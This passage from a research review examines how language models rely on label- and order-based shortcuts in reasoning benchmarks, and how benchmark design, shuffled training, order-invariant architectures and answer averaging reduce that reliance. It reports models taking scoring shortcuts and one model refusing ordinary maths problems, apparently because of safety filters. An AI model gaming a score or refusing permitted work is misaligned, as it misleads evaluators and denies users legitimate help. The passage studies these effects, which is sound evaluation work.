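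6. Use enough problems. If a model changes between right and wrong on 20% of pairs, it takes about 700 pairs for a 5-point difference to be three times its standard error.
7. Report the accuracy on each version, the share of problems that a model gets right on all of them, and the number that change in each direction. State the effort setting, and count how many wrong answers follow the cue.
8. If the answers are rules or programs, check them on renamed problems and on new ones.
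9. Publish the generator along with the problems, so that other people can look for cues that the designer missed.

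## Whether larger models, longer reasoning or different training remove the effect

Designers can keep order cues out of new benchmarks, but older tests still contain them, as do many of the lists and networks that people give to models in practice, so it would help if models ignored these cues. Larger models with longer reasoning may eventually ignore them without special effort. Researchers have also tried training models on many orders, changing how a model keeps track of position, and averaging a model's answers over altered versions of a problem.

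### Larger models and longer reasoning

More capable models often do better when a problem is presented in a new way. In tests by Herbst and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B was much less sensitive to the format of a graph than the smaller models were. GPT-5.4 made almost no errors on Jiang and Zhai's reworded problems once it reasoned at length.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test. They changed the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in 13 ways that a program can undo. Some changes affected words, such as replacing "least" with "most" and stating in the prompt that "most" now means "least". Others reversed the order of sentences, words or letters, mixed in the text of a second problem, or wrote the problem into a grid. For all but one of the 13, they explained the change in the prompt and told the model to restore the text before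 solving the problem.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The accuracy of two smaller open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, fell by 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters caused the refusals.

These results reflect decoding more than label order. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, but the columns break up every word. All the models coped fairly well with the changes to words, which are the closest to relabelling. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in their training and the sizes of GPT-5.4 and Gemini aren't public.

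Longer reasoning didn't help Nemotron-7B when it couldn't restore the text. When problems were written around the edge of a rectangle, the model produced an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of them. Some attempts probably reached the 32,000-token limit before finishing.

Long reasoning may even lower a model's accuracy. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on it as the number of earlier problems grew. While solving the last problem, the models they examined still directed 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and later layers to the earlier ones. This is consistent with old working interfering with new working, but the researchers didn't test whether removing this attention would restore the scores.

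Reasoning models, though not the newest ones, had less favourable results on logic problems. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced rules with logically equivalent ones, for example changing "if P, then Q" to "not P, or Q". OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when given the same prompt again. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

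Liu and colleagues argue that added difficulty isn't the main cause. They compared two rewritten versions of the same problems and found that o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% and from wrong to right on 10.8%. They argue that if difficulty were responsible, most changes would go in one direction. But this result shows only that the two rewritten versions were about equally hard, and both could still be harder than the original, on which accuracy was up to 20 points higher. They also measured random variation on the original problems, which may understate it for the rewritten versions if those are harder, because a model's answers probably vary more on problems it finds difficult.

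### The newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, 16 of them released after the team finished writing the test in late July 2026. The test has 544 prompts, more than half with an image. The prompts set simple tasks, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, that people can do but that at least one earlier model had failed. They come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the picture.

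Each model made six attempts at every prompt. The strictest score is the probability that four attempts at each of the four prompts, chosen at random from the six, are all correct. If c of the six attempts at a prompt are correct, the probability for that prompt is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family's score is the product of these probabilities over its four prompts. A single mistake in a family's 24 attempts therefore lowers its score from 100% to 5/15, or 33%.

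| Model | One attempt, highest effort | All 16 attempts, low effort | All 16 attempts, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 35.3% | 67.6% |

More reasoning usually helped, but mostly on text tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, which has little to do with order bias.

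Failure on one prompt was a weak predictor of failure on the rest of its family. Gemini 4 Carbon's average probability of getting all four attempts at a single prompt right was 93.8%. If failures on the four prompts were unrelated, the family score would be about 77.4% (0.938⁴), close to the actual 80.5%. So the models usually had the skill that a family tests but failed on the details of one prompt. This resembles sensitivity to presentation, but a variant can have a different picture and answer, so it isn't simply a rewording of the same problem.

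In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, such as by giving the standard answer to an altered riddle. This figure is approximate because another language model classified the answers.

Kelly and colleagues don't give separate scores for variants with new names. No published test seems to have given any of these newer models the same graphs with both ordered and shuffled names, so nobody knows how much label order affects them.

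Language models can do more than follow such cues. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Kelly and colleagues cite as examples of recent progress. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and no one had an answer that a careless test could have revealed. But a model that can find a proof may still list the alphabet if that scores a point. In the experiment with trains, GPT-5-mini found more real rules at higher effort but also took more shortcuts. The proofs therefore don't show that a score on any particular benchmark is valid.

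### Training on many orders

If a model prefers some orders because it has seen them often, showing it other orders might remove the preference. He and colleagues tried this with three logic datasets of about 1,000 training problems each. They fine-tuned three small models on the original problems alone, or on the originals plus one copy of each with its premises in random order. These are the average scores over the three datasets:

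| Model | Trained on originals, tested on original order | Trained on originals, tested on shuffled order | Trained with shuffled copies, tested on original order | Trained with shuffled copies, tested on shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% | 52.9% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 58.7% | 58.4% |

Training on the shuffled copies raised scores by 7 to 14 points, with similar gains on both orders. The models had hardly depended on the original order before this training. For Llama 3, the gap between the two orders widened slightly, from 1.1 to 1.7 points. The averages give little evidence that the training made the models less sensitive to order, though they can't show how often individual answers changed.

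The shuffled copies still helped when He and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of training steps, so more data isn't the whole reason for the gain. Shuffling may also help by making it harder to memorise the 1,000 texts, which a model can easily do when they stay fixed over several rounds of training.

The researchers also shuffled the steps of worked solutions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and noted which steps depended on which. In the problem about Rex, the step concluding that he is a fep has to follow the step concluding that he is a dax, but a step about a different animal could go anywhere. Adding solutions with valid reorderings raised average scores by about 1 to 5 points. Random reorderings, which ignored the dependencies, usually did worse. On one dataset, Llama 3's accuracy with shuffled premises was 76.9% after training on valid reorderings and 69.2% after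 training on random ones.

More variety in the training orders didn't always help. Shuffling both premises and steps usually gave lower scores than shuffling steps alone. Accuracy on the original order was 77.3% with one shuffled copy added, 83.5% with three and 77.7% with five. Some of these changes may be noise. When the researchers limited how far the training orders could depart from the original, neighbouring settings gave Llama 3 scores of 75.9%, 64.3% and 74.8%, with no obvious pattern.

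The study trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on shuffled premises can also handle shuffled edges or new names. Other results suggest that the benefit might carry over only partly. Models fine-tuned on graph problems did best when the problems used the wording they had trained on, and Jiang and Zhai's model still gave different answers to many reworded problems after reinforcement learning on other relations.

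*GRAIN* tests this kind of transfer more directly. Its training set presents every graph in eight versions, with plain or realistic wording and four kinds of node names. The model doesn't search the graph itself. It writes the graph out as structured data, and an ordinary algorithm finds the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model gets one reward for a correct answer and another for a correct graph:

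graph reward = edges in both graphs / edges in either graph.

If the true graph has five edges and the model lists four of them plus a wrong one, the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing the answer correctly does not increase this reward, so it encourages the model to read the whole graph.

After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy was 15.77% lower on unfamiliar names and settings. *GRAIN* reduced that gap by about half, to 7.80%, by training on varied names. An algorithm searches the graph, so these results are evidence about how well the model reads a graph from text, not how well it finds a path through it.

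### A model that can't see node order

Training can only weaken a preference, but a change to the model's design can prevent it from detecting some kinds of order. GTLM, the model in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, is designed so that it cannot detect the order in which a prompt lists a graph's nodes.

An ordinary language model numbers its tokens from the start of the prompt and lets each token use only the text before it, so moving a node in the list changes both its position numbers and the earlier text it can use. GTLM restarts the numbering at zero for each node, so the third word of a node's text has the same position wherever the node appears. It also lets each node's text use the text of every other node, including those later in the list.

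The model still needs to know which nodes share an edge. It gets this from numbers added to its attention scores, which control how much one token takes from another. For a token i in node u and a token j in node v, the score is

qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(u, v).

The first term depends on the contents of the two tokens and their positions within their own nodes (d is a scaling constant). The second depends on how u and v are connected in the graph, including how far apart they are, and is zero if they are the same node. The formula doesn't use the order of the list, so reordering the nodes doesn't change the scores or the answer.

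This was tested on graphs built so that each node holds filler text, a code, the name of the next node to visit and a decoy name. The question gives a starting node and asks for the code reached after two or four moves. GTLM and an ordinary language model, both based on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, were trained on the same 16,000 graphs and then tested on each test graph with its nodes in 11 different orders.

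For graphs of 128 nodes and two moves, the ordinary model scored 94.0% when the nodes on the path came first and in the right order. It scored 37.3% when they came in reverse order about three-quarters of the way through the list, which is the 56.7-point difference mentioned earlier. GTLM scored 100% on the same graphs in every order. Over all the tests, its prediction stayed the same in 11,997 of 12,000 comparisons, and the author attributes the other three to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

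The ordinary model was small and gave the code without writing out any reasoning, so a current reasoning model would probably vary much less. The design also has costs:

- Someone has to supply the edges as data. GTLM can't use its special treatment of order on a graph described in a paragraph until someone has extracted the graph.
- Each training step takes about twice as long as for an ordinary model, and a user needs access to the model's internal numbers to adapt it.
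- Node names remain part of the text, so the design doesn't remove a preference for visiting B after A. Relabelling could still change an answer.

A program calculates the distances between nodes before the model starts and supplies them through the numbers added to the attention scores, so a high score on shortest-path questions doesn't show that the model can work out distances from a list of edges. In the test with the codes, however, distances weren't enough. On a version with 32 nodes and three moves, a rule that used only distances scored 15.6%, compared with 99% for GTLM.

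Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to logic. They turn each problem into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one fact at a time and ends in "true" or "false". If the facts are tested in a fixed order, logically equivalent rules produce the same diagram. The language model receives a numerical summary of the diagram along with the text, and then gives more consistent answers to reworded problems. Like GTLM, the method needs a formal version of the structure, from which an ordinary program can often compute the answer without a language model.

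### Averaging over altered versions

Users who can't retrain a model can still ask it the same question in several forms. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, analyse a general version of this method. An editor, which can be a simple program or another language model, makes one copy of the problem for each possible value of the cue. The model answers every copy, and the final prediction is an average:

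f(x) = w₁ M(x₁) + w₂ M(x₂) + … + wₙ M(xₙ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the copies, M is the probability the model gives to a particular answer, and the weights add up to 1. The copies are the same whichever value the original problem had, so if the weights are fixed, that value can't affect the result.

In one test by Matton and colleagues, a model judges whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the prompt ends with the user saying that they think it is correct, that they think it is incorrect, or that they are unsure. Suppose the model would give a solution a 60% chance of being correct if the user's comment had no influence, but gives it 92%, 17% and 60% with the three comments. The average is 56%, slightly too low, but a solution the model thought more likely to be correct would still get a higher average. Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights preserve the ranking of solutions if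 a given cue shifts the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount for every problem. They also describe weights that can correct the probabilities themselves, but these require access to the model's token probabilities and stronger assumptions.

To create strong shortcuts, they fine-tuned six small models on data in which the cue nearly always matched the answer, then reversed the match in the test. A second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the cue. The scores below are the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is what guessing would give:

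| Task and model | No correction | Equal-weight average | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, fine-tuned | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| Mathematics, not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

Averaging did about as well as training on data without the cue. But the user has to know the cue and its possible values in advance and run a query for each value, so three opinions take three queries instead of one. For biographies, averaging also required a strong language model to change the names and pronouns without changing anything else.

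Matton and colleagues point out that averaging over the order of multiple-choice options is a special case of their method. Averaging over label order is harder, because ten names can be assigned to ten nodes in 3,628,800 ways. A user could try five or ten random relabellings, translate the answers back into the original names and take the most common one. The paper's proofs don't cover this sampling, since they concern questions with two possible answers and an average over every value of the cue.

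Such a vote also can't give a model an ability it lacks. Averaging over jumbled names would stop GPT-3.5 from benefiting from alphabetical order, but the model would then probably fail on Agrawal and colleagues' ordered chains as well as the jumbled ones.

### Changing the model or changing the benchmark

Training on varied names is the most direct way to get a model that doesn't use the cue, and voting over relabelled copies is an option for those who can't train the model. GTLM helps if the effect comes from the order in which the data lists the nodes, but not if it comes from their names.

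To remove the cue from a benchmark, the designer has to assign the names at random, regardless of the models' size or training. This doesn't change any preference a model already has, so the model may still follow it on a user's network.

Random names can serve both aims if developers also use the generator to make training problems. Following alphabetical order then earns no extra reward, so training doesn't reinforce it.
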